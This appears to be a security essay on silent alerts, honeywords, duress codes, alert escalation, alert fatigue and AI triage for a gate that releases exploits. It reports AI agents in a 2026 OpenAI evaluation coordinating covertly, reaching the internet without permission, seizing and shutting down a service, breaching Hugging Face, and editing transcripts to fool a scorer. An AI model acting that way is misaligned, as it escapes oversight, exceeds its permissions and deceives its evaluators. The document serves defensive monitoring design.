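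The system usually shows a plain refusal and silently alerts the security officers. Honest researchers get the same refusal whenever the colleague who must confirm is in a meeting, so it reveals little to a thief. The company can therefore keep the alert secret without letting anything dangerous happen. Granting the request to avoid arousing suspicion might help the company learn more about the intruder, but it removes the gate's protection, which isn't worth it when the request is for an exploit.

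A silent alert gives the officer time to copy the logs and work out which accounts and machines are affected, because an intruder who doesn't know about the alert may carry on. An intruder who finds out may delete files, alter records or leave through a second stolen account that nobody has noticed yet. Keeping the alert silent partly addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that an attacker might undo the record of a breach.

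AI agents may also adapt to a check they can observe. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that the agents edited transcripts of their own activity so that an automated scorer would not notice cheating. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The analysis is only indirect evidence, because the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than avoid an alert, but it is a reason to keep any sign of an alert out of the text that a tool returns to an agent.

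A drawback of a secret alarm is that it deters nobody, whereas a burglar who sees an alarm box may choose another house. An operator can recover some deterrence by announcing that the system sends silent alerts while keeping each alert secret. It is also safer to design the system for attackers who know about the alerts. Clark and Hengartner assume that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only the passwords.

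Silence also leaves honest people uninformed. Until the officer calls, the researcher on holiday doesn't know that a thief has the session and can't warn anyone or check other accounts. If the alert was false, the company may have investigated a researcher without ever telling them. The officer should call the account's owner on a number already on file, unless the owner is a suspect. After closing the case, the company should tell the owner what happened, with a fixed limit on how long it can postpone this.

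An alert that employees can't see is a form of covert monitoring. NIST tells organisations to obtain a legal opinion on their monitoring, and to coordinate with management, legal, security, privacy and human-resources officials when they monitor particular individuals more closely because of a suspected risk. It also provides for additional monitoring of privileged users, who can do more damage than other staff. The company can make silent alerts less objectionable by describing the triggers in the agreement each researcher signs before getting access. The alerts should also cover only events at the authentication gate. If managers start using them to see who works late, researchers will have good reason to avoid the system.

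### Honeywords: decoy passwords that raise an alarm

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes a silent alert for the theft of a password file. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. A thief who copies the file can guess billions of passwords on another computer until the hashes match, and then log in without the website being able to distinguish the thief from the owner.

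In their scheme, the file holds k hashes for each user i, where k is typically 20. One belongs to the real password and the other 19 belong to honeywords, which are invented passwords that look plausible. The website doesn't record which is which. A separate, hardened server called the honeychecker stores a single number c(i), the position of the real password in the list. A login then works as follows:

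1. The user types a password, and the website computes its hash.
2. If the hash matches none of the 20, the website treats it as an ordinary wrong password.
3. If it matches the hash in position j, the website sends the honeychecker the pair (i, j).
4. If j equals c(i), the login proceeds. If not, someone has typed a honeyword, and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

If the honeywords are indistinguishable from real passwords, a thief who has recovered all 20 passwords for an account has a 5% chance of picking the real one and a 95% chance of raising the alarm. The chance of getting into two accounts without raising it is one in 400. In practice, honeywords will be less convincing, since a user's password may contain a private joke that a generator wouldn't produce. But even a 25% chance of detection per account would catch a thief who tries ten accounts about 94% of the time.

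The honeychecker can signal the website to refuse the login, or it can let the login proceed and send a silent alarm to an administrator. Other options are to admit the thief to an isolated copy of the system, record the session in more detail, or lock the account until the owner sets a new password. Juels and Rivest recommend running the website and the honeychecker under different administrators and operating systems, so that one intrusion is unlikely to compromise both. The honeychecker accepts only two commands, one to store a position and one to check it. A thief who steals only its database learns which of 20 positions holds each real password, but not the passwords themselves. A thief who also has the website's password file is no better off than if the website had never used honeywords.

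Juels and Rivest's design fails open when the honeychecker is unreachable. The website temporarily accepts any of the 20 passwords and saves the checks for later. Juels and Rivest consider the added risk small because an outsider guessing at the login page still has only 20 acceptable answers per user, instead of one. The risk is greater with a thief who already has the password file, since every password on the list now works. Juels and Rivest acknowledge that the thief can also cause the outage by cutting the connection. The saved checks would still raise the alarm afterwards, but they are stored on the machine the thief has broken into, and the thief may be able to alter them.

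Failing open may suit a shopping site, where a lost connection would otherwise lock out every customer, but it doesn't suit the exploit gate.

Outsiders can also provoke false alarms in this scheme. Suppose the system makes honeywords by changing the last two digits of the real password. Someone who has phished one user's password, but has never seen the password file, can type variations of it. With 19 honeywords among the 99 other endings, each guess has about a 19% chance of hitting one, and five different guesses have about a 66% chance. If the company resets every user's password after a single hit, an outsider with one phished password can disrupt the whole site. With a random three-digit ending, the chance per guess falls to about 2%.

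Ignoring doubtful hits would also be a mistake, because a thief who has the file could make a real attack look like a prank. Juels and Rivest therefore call for a calibrated response. Their recommended method can store 100 passwords per user in ten groups of ten, with the passwords in each group differing only in their digits. The system could ignore hits in the real password's group, where a typing mistake or a phisher's guess would land, and raise the alarm for the other 90 passwords. A thief with the file would still trigger the alarm nine times in ten. Juels and Rivest also suggest adding fake accounts. These have no users to phish, so a hit on one is strong evidence that someone has stolen the file.

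An operator can use the same idea at an AI gate by planting things that no legitimate request would touch. The software company might store a fake credential for the exploit tool in a folder that researchers have no reason to open, and page an officer whenever someone uses it. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems but gives no details. Decoys need care with AI agents, because an agent told to explore a file system may pick up a fake credential without bad intent. The alert would still be useful, since it would show the agent's owner that its instructions or permissions need narrowing.

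### Duress passwords: appearing to comply while calling for help

An honest approver may confirm a request because someone is threatening them, and the gate can't distinguish that approval from a voluntary one. The approver can signal the threat by entering a duress password, which appears to work normally but also sends a silent alert.

Clark and Hengartner describe the standard version, which burglar-alarm companies sell. An employee has one code for normal use and another for emergencies, perhaps the same code with its last two digits reversed. Either code turns off the alarm and opens the building, but the emergency code also alerts the police. An intruder who watches the employee type can't tell which code it was. A reversed code is easy to remember under stress, but people often swap digits by mistake, so it would cause some false alarms.

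How well this works depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs to avoid the police gains nothing by making the employee enter the other code too, because the first one may already have raised the alarm. But the attacker can demand both codes in writing and pick one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. With four emergency codes and one real code, that chance falls to one in five.

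The method fails against an attacker who needs just one genuine transaction and can leave before help arrives. Clark and Hengartner's example is a robber at a cash machine that gives out marked banknotes when the customer enters the duress PIN. The robber makes the victim withdraw money twice with two different PINs, and one of the withdrawals must produce ordinary notes. They propose locking the account for longer than the robber can wait if anyone uses two different valid PINs within a set time. The lock must not depend on which PIN came first, or the robber would learn which one was real. This remedy still fails if the robber knows that the victim used the real PIN shortly before the robbery.

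Someone who coerces the colleague into approving an exploit request is like the robber, because they need only one genuine approval. Opening the door and calling for help, as the alarm company does, is unsuitable here because nobody can recall the exploit once the attacker has it. But an immediate refusal would reveal that the colleague had used the duress code and put them in danger.

The company could avoid both problems by holding every finished exploit for 30 minutes after approval. With either code, the screen would show that the request was approved and the result was on its way. After a duress code, the gate would never release the exploit, and the officer would have half an hour to get help to the colleague. The delay has to apply to every request, because otherwise the attacker would recognise it as a sign that an alert had been sent. It slows honest work, although a defender in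 an emergency could use the override. It also protects the colleague only if help arrives within the half-hour, so an approver who works alone in a remote place may need a different arrangement.

### A named officer or a shared queue

Many organisations send alerts to a shared mailbox or chat channel, so that whoever is free can deal with them. Suppose three security officers each have a 0.7 chance of answering in time when they believe the alert is theirs. If they act independently, the chance that at least one answers is

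1 − (1 − 0.7)³ = 1 − 0.027 = 0.973.

In a shared queue, each officer can assume that one of the others has taken the alert. If this lowers each officer's chance to 0.4, the total becomes

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784.

The share of unanswered alerts rises from about one in 37 to more than one in five. These figures are illustrative, but an operator can measure its own rate by sending test alerts at random times and recording who answers.

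A single named officer answers an alert with probability 0.7, compared with 0.784 for the shared queue. A queue shared by three people is more reliable than one officer as long as each person's chance of answering stays above about 0.33. Naming an officer therefore helps only if the system passes unanswered alerts to another named person. The probabilities below assume that each officer has five minutes to answer.

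| Minutes after the alert | Who is responsible | Chance that someone has answered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Owner | 0.700 |
| 5 to 10 | Deputy | 0.910 |
| 10 to 15 | Head of security | 0.973 |
| After 15 | Nobody; the gate suspends access | Not applicable |

The shared queue does better in the first five minutes. The named sequence overtakes it once the deputy is paged, provided that people who ignore a shared alert at first don't return to it later. The operator can shorten the steps if ten minutes is too long. If the company pages an officer 100 times a year, the automatic suspension will take effect about three times, which is a modest disruption.

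That estimate assumes the officers fail independently. If the paging service is down for one alert in 50, the chance that someone answers falls to 0.98 × 0.973, or about 0.954. The automatic suspension also covers this case if the gate can carry it out without the paging service.

A named officer can be absent, coerced or complicit. Escalation deals with absence, but a coerced or complicit officer will probably answer promptly to stop the alert from reaching anyone else. An acknowledgement should therefore not end the escalation. If the officer dismisses the alert, the system should send the deputy the alert and the reason for dismissal. Officers could also have a duress code that appears to dismiss an alert but sends it to the deputy as urgent. If the alert is about the officer, the system should skip that officer.

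Naming an officer also gives attackers a specific person to distract, phish or threaten. The company can reduce this risk by rotating the duty and keeping the roster off its ordinary internal pages. The roster assigns a permanent role, such as "security officer on call", to one named person per shift. The incoming officer should have to accept the duty at each handover, because otherwise an alert can go to someone who believes the shift is over.

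NIST's catalogue leaves most of these choices to the organisation. Control SI-4(5) requires alerts to "personnel or roles" when signs of compromise appear, but the organisation decides who they are and which signs count. It could name the "security team" and send every alert to a shared mailbox. SI-4(7) is closer to the design here because it covers notifying incident responders whom the organisation identifies "by name and/or by role". SI-4(12) covers alerts based on information from outside the system, such as a report about a possible insider. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, which sets out controls for cloud services that the US government uses, lists SI-4(5) but not SI-4(7).

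Other controls cover a failure of the log itself. Under AU-5, an organisation alerts designated people when logging fails, and CSF Tools' *AU-5* notes that the organisation may decide to do nothing more. An enhancement, AU-5(2), requires the alert within a set time. STIG Viewer's *Real-time Alerts* explains that "real-time" means seconds or less from detection to alert, and lists the enhancement only for high-impact systems. That deadline applies to sending the alert, and none of these controls sets one for a person to answer it, so an organisation could satisfy them all even if nobody read the alert for days.

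NIST also requires regular tests of monitoring tools under SI-4(9). These tests should include the officers who receive the alerts. A monthly exercise could trigger a harmless alert at an inconvenient hour and check whether the officer answered, found the right session and was able to stop it.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI received several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence for 2026.

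| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
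| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service and shut it down |
| 7 July | No new alert | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | No alert that revealed the breach | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders found the connection to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the evaluation |

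People investigated the alert of 27 June, but their response was wrong. A named owner, a deputy and a timed escalation would have made no difference, because someone did respond. The arithmetic above covers only whether an alert gets a response.

OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice. A plausible reason is that tracing the scan to a test of hacking skills seemed to settle the matter, since scanning a network looks normal in such a test. But knowing where the scan came from did not establish whether the agents had permission to do it. The responders had also found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network.

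OpenAI's new rule, under which staff pause an activity unless they can show that the alert is false, might have changed the outcome. The scan was real, so the rule, read strictly, would have required a pause. But a responder who counts any activity from a known test as a false positive would still have let the run continue. OpenAI should therefore define a false positive as an event that did not happen or that someone had authorised. The rule also applies to the monitors that read models' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool.

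The leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board when they dealt with the July shutdown, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June. If each alert had listed earlier sightings on the same system, including those by staff, the responders on 5 July would have known that the agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for weeks. They might then have treated the failed service as part of a larger problem.

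OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation at each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover what the team saw in May and what the responders found in June. The new protocol applies to employees' observations as well as automated alerts. It will specify which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and restart. The company is also adding sensors on individual machines, a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, and automated tests of whether its controls work. Much of this was still under development when OpenAI published the report in August.

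OpenAI claims that its current monitors, had they been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built those monitors and made this estimate after studying the incident. It actually had more warning than that, since the June alert came two weeks before the breach. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, which conceded only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

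According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in May, the alert in June and the shutdown. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who knew what before the restart.

The evaluations restarted on 7 July, two days after the shutdown, after responders had removed a shared credential and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. By the next day, agents were on the internet again. The decision to restart deserved at least as much scrutiny as the decision not to stop in June. Whoever approves a restart should have to read every earlier alert and staff report about the system and record why each one no longer matters.

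## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a danger for an officer who has already opened hundreds of alerts and found nothing behind most of them. The share of alerts that are false depends largely on how rare intruders are. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts of June and July 2026, so alert fatigue doesn't explain what went wrong in that case.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector raises an alert for 90% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the honest ones. The officer gets 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real because honest requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

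Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real, as it did for failed checks. With r again the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and e the false-positive rate, it is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)e).

For half of the alerts to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so e = rd / (1 − r). Here e would have to be 9 / 999,990, or about 0.0009%, roughly 110 times lower than the detector's 0.1%. Better detection would barely help, because a detector that caught every malicious request would raise 10 true alerts instead of 9, still alongside 1,000 false ones.

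Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. If the detector raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real when it flags every intrusion record, and 58% are real when it flags 70% of them. He doubted that any detector could have a false-alarm rate that low and catch at least half of the intrusions.

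Axelsson also thought that a modest number of alarms could be a problem. He believed, but did not test, that an officer who might have time to investigate 100 false alarms a day would not bother if there were at most two real ones alongside them. In support, he mentioned old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms.

Malicious requests are more common among failed second confirmations than among all requests. If all 1,000,000 requests need a confirmation, and it fails for one honest request in 1,000 and every malicious one, about one failure in 100 is malicious, as calculated earlier. Paging an officer for every failure would be no better than using the detector. But the company can apply a further test to the failures alone, such as whether the colleague reported an unexpected prompt. If that test flags 90% of the malicious failures and 0.9% of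 the honest ones, half of the pages will be real. The detector, which checks all requests, needed a false-positive rate a thousand times lower to achieve the same result.

This advantage shrinks if the confirmation is unreliable. If colleagues miss 5% of honest prompts, about 50,000 honest requests fail, and the further test can pick out only 0.018% of them. The test also can't find an intruder whose request a colleague approved, because that request never fails confirmation.

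### Overload, distrust and rare targets

People use "alert fatigue" for three effects with different causes. The simplest is overload, when more alerts arrive than people have time to read. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company network where six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 500 hours, a full working week for 13 people.

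People can learn to distrust alarms even when they have plenty of time to respond to them. If a hospital monitor sounds whenever a sensor slips off a patient's finger, nurses learn that most alarms need no treatment, and they may then respond more slowly when a patient does need treatment. This distrust depends more on the share of alarms that are false than on the number of alarms.

People can also miss a rare target even when they trust the alarm and are looking for the target. In laboratory studies, volunteers searching for an object in cluttered pictures miss a larger share of the targets when few pictures contain one. They get used to answering "nothing there" and stop searching sooner. An officer who opens every alert can likewise overlook a real threat after a hundred harmless alerts.

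Hiring more officers reduces overload, but if 99% of alerts are false, the new officers will learn to distrust them too. Removing false alerts helps with all three effects because officers have fewer alerts to read and a larger share of them are real, but real alerts will still be rare at a company with two intruders a year.

### What security analysts report

*99% False Positives* (2022), by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, takes its title from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms at his workplace that were false. The researchers surveyed 20 staff of security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. The researchers recruited through managers they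 knew, so these numbers don't represent the profession. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a false alarm. Most of the alarms behind the 99% estimate were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool finds what it was built to find but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a table whose name included the word "drop". "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack. The analysts couldn't switch off the rule, because a real attack would use the same words.

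Better detection software won't remove benign triggers, because recognizing them takes information about the business that the software lacks. Another analyst described a flood of unusual network traffic from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling the monitoring team. At the exploit gate, a planned test of the prompt service would look like an attack on it. The company can reduce such alarms by giving officers a calendar of planned changes. It should write narrow exceptions with an end date, because a broad one can also cover an intruder's activity.

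Distrust may have contributed to the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a new detection tool found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many centres disable such features because they don't trust the tools enough to let them interrupt business. False alarms can therefore lead people to switch off automatic responses as well as ignore alerts. If the officers at the software company lose confidence in the gate's alerts, they may also ask for the automatic suspension after 15 minutes to be switched off.

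People who have time to examine an alarm can judge it fairly accurately without being able to say why. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports on 12 employees of a security centre who were shown real alarms that the centre had received. 83% of their decisions were correct, but they could seldom justify them correctly. The study is small and did not measure fatigue, but it is a reason for a deputy who reviews a dismissed alert to look at the evidence afresh instead of relying on the officer's written explanation.

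### Approval prompts for AI agents

The colleague who confirms exploit requests can develop the same fatigue as the officer. If almost every prompt is harmless, approving without reading rarely has a visible consequence. The best figures on this fatigue come from coding agents, which may ask users for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had risen to 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they do read some requests, although they may reject plans for reasons other than safety. Measuring carelessness requires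 presenting users with requests that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The breakdown below is based on the published totals.

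| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If the company had required both to approve a command before it ran, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. A tired human reviewer may add very little as a second confirmation after an AI one, partly because the same commands mislead both.

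The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits fatigue, but testers approved about 83% even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and none had their own files at stake. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to plant each command, so the later results may also overrepresent testers who clicked quickly from the start. The company was promoting the classifier. Its study is not evidence of how often colleagues would approve a thief's request for an exploit.

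People did better in a smaller study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which had 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The prompts were in plain language and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. The better result is consistent with people missing rare targets, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that explanation.

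Yan also tested whether people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. One group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

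Fatigue can also lead people to switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, according to the August figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear, for example by showing a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. These reports only cover things that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

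Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the system to decide alone in future. If a colleague quickly approved 20 of a researcher's requests at the exploit gate, that would be a reason to check whether the colleague still reads them, not to stop requiring approval.

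Attackers may learn to exploit alert fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Raising fewer alerts and prompts

A company can avoid many prompts by limiting what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts which folders the agent can change and which servers it can contact. The agent works without asking inside these limits, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The operating system enforces the limits even when the user isn't paying attention. The sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because an agent with an open connection could send out any secret it can read.

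*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The sandbox therefore prevented most of the potential interruptions, and the AI reviewer reduced the rest from 720 to three, but the reviewer can also approve a harmful action.

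Asking people to review more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less attentive with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten harmful actions a day. If the system refers the 50 riskiest actions, including eight of the harmful ones, a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions referred stops about seven. If it refers 500 actions, including all ten harmful ones, but the reviewer catches only half of those, the reviewer stops five. The paper's results come from a model, not from observing people, so an operator would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

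Removing a trigger may remove the only sign of an intrusion, so the gate should keep recording events that no longer page anyone, and someone should review them periodically. Limiting an agent's attempts after a refusal also reduces the number of prompts. For example, Claude Code's auto mode stops trying alternatives after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

### Grouping, ranking and a budget for pages

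*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews work since 2015 on how security teams can filter alerts, rank them, link related ones and add context. Ranking doesn't always require AI. Uetz and colleagues tested a method that scores each alert on simple facts, such as how many alerts the same computer produced within a minute and how many different detection rules it set off within an hour. The number of different rules is useful because an intruder who moves through several stages tends to trigger different ones, while a faulty program tends to trigger one repeatedly.

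They tested the method on eight sets of alerts, using the other seven to choose the weights for each set. The hardest set contained 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. An analyst who read only the top 10% of the method's ranking would have found 43 of the true alerts. Ranking by the severity level that each rule's writer had assigned would have put an average of 28.6 in the top 10%. In another set, the method's top 10% contained 50 of 51 true alerts, compared with 7.7 when ranked by severity.

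This is good evidence that ranking can reduce overload, but the analyst would still distrust the result. The top 10% of the hardest set is about 919 alerts, and fewer than 5% of them are real. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network, and nobody tested whether the ranking made analysts more attentive. The ranking also works best when it uses events from the half-hour after an alert, which is too slow for a request that could produce an exploit in two minutes. An intruder who knows the method could leave long gaps between steps to keep each score low.

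Grouping combines alerts about one event into a single case. If the prompt service fails and 300 confirmations time out, one page is enough. But the group can hide an alert with a different cause. A replay of an old approval during the outage should trigger a separate page, because the outage doesn't explain it. The gate should therefore group only alerts with the same cause, and show the officer when a new kind of alert appears for an account already in a group.

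Severity labels on their own are a weak guide. In the tests by Uetz and colleagues, they did little or no better than chance on three of the eight sets. They become more useful when the operator limits how many alerts can be given the highest severity. The company might allow each officer two pages a week. If a new rule would exceed that limit, its author has to improve it or retire another rule. The limit should apply when rules are designed, never when alerts are delivered. Otherwise an insider could use it up with false alerts and then act unobserved. If an attack produces 20 pages in a night, the officer needs all 20, grouped by cause.

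Most pages can be false even when a budget limits their number. If an officer receives 100 pages a year and the company has two intruders a year, each causing at most one page, at least 98% of the pages will be false. For half to be real, the company could send only four pages a year, and rules that strict would probably miss an intruder. Officers at the exploit gate will therefore have to stay attentive to alerts that are mostly false, even after the company has removed as many as it safely can.

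### Seeded test alerts

Planting alerts whose correct answer is known can show whether officers are still attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output, so that a missed error reveals that the reviewer's judgement has weakened. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands used the same method and revealed a problem that the 97% approval rate could not. However, it measured each person's attention only once, so it provides no evidence that regular tests make people more careful.

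Realistic tests might help with alert fatigue by making alerts that require action less unusual. If two of the officer's 100 pages a year require action, adding one test a month raises that to 14 of 112. The tests also give the officer practice at ending a session. The officer should learn that an alert was a test only after recording a decision, and if a colleague approves a test prompt, that approval must not release anything.

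A few tests give little information about an officer's reliability. If an officer handles all 12 tests in a year correctly, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A perfect year of weekly tests would lower that limit to about 6%. At $100 for each investigation, weekly tests cost $5,200 a year. The main risk is that an officer who sees too many tests may assume that the next strange alert is also a test, so the tests should vary in timing and content. Results should lead first to changes in the alerts or the workload, because officers who expect punishment for a miss have a reason to find out which alerts are tests.

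The same paper suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review. For the exploit gate, the second measure would exclude a colleague whose deadline depends on the exploit. Both measures would be easy to try, but the company would have to use its seeded tests to find out whether they help.

### AI triage

In AI triage, a model decides which alerts an officer sees. This reduces overload more than any other remedy, and the model isn't subject to fatigue. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But when the model wrongly closes an alert, the officer has no reason to look for it.

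Reducing false alarms can let more excessive actions through, as happened with Anthropic's classifier. Its fast first stage, tuned for caution, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. A slower second stage rechecked everything the first had blocked, which cut the harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of excessive actions missed to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewer missed just under 10% of similar cases, but those were synthetic.

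In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not authorise overwriting its history. A bound approval avoids this kind of error because the user approves the exact action, so the classifier does not have to infer consent.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% is low enough for a coding agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, but far too high for paging an officer. At the service with 1,000,000 requests a day, the officer would get about 4,000 false pages a day and eight or nine true ones. An operator can't assume that a classifier built to replace approval prompts will also work as an alarm.

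Lagonsin (2026), in *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, reports on an analysis in which Secure.com, a security vendor, warns that a model can classify a real attack as harmless and leave no ticket for anyone to question. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and its estimates of how often this happens are hard to verify. Still, it sensibly recommends sending uncertain cases to people, reviewing alerts the system has closed, and searching for intruders without waiting for an alert.

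Reviewing a small random sample of closed alerts finds mistakes slowly. If a model closes 1,000 alerts a day and one of them is real, an officer who checks 50 a day will find a real one every 20 days on average. Planting test alerts is faster, because the company knows which ones the model should have sent to an officer. The test alerts must resemble attacks the model has not seen, or the company will only measure how well it recognizes familiar ones.

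For the exploit gate, the safest use of AI triage is to add context to alerts and rank the less urgent ones. The triage system should not be able to close a reported prompt, a replayed approval or an emergency override. These events are rare enough that a person can examine each one, so closing them automatically would save little time and could hide the most important alert.

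## Insiders who suppress alerts

An insider can deliberately keep anyone from acting on a real alert, a failure that fatigue causes by accident. Suppose an engineer who helps run the exploit gate wants a working exploit to sell. If the engineer asks for one, the colleague who receives the prompt may report it, and the gate will page an officer. But the engineer knows which events cause a page, may have permission to change the settings, and can give colleagues a plausible explanation.

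### Five points at which an insider can defeat an alert

An alert begins when an event matches a rule. The system then records the event and delivers a message, a person interprets it, and someone follows up.

| Stage | What an insider could do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Switch it off, or add an exception that covers their own activity | Approval by someone in another team, and a notice to officers of every change |
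| Record | Alter or delete entries, or make them expire early | A log that reveals tampering, and a copy the insider cannot delete |
| Delivery | Block or redirect the message | A heartbeat and a second route |
| Judgement | Give a false explanation, or collude with the recipient | Evidence from someone the insider does not control |
| Follow-up | Join the investigation, or close it early | Investigators who had no access to the affected system |

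An insider can suppress an alert by defeating any one of the five stages in its chain. If each stage has an independent 95% chance of withstanding the attempt, the alert has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting through. Adding a second chain with its own rules, records and recipients would raise the chance that at least one alert gets through to about 95%. To match that with a single chain, the company would have to cut the failure rate of every stage from 5% to about 1%. Adding the second chain is usually easier, provided that no single administrator controls both.

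### Changing a rule without review

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The change was made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. xAI said that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company did not disclose what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

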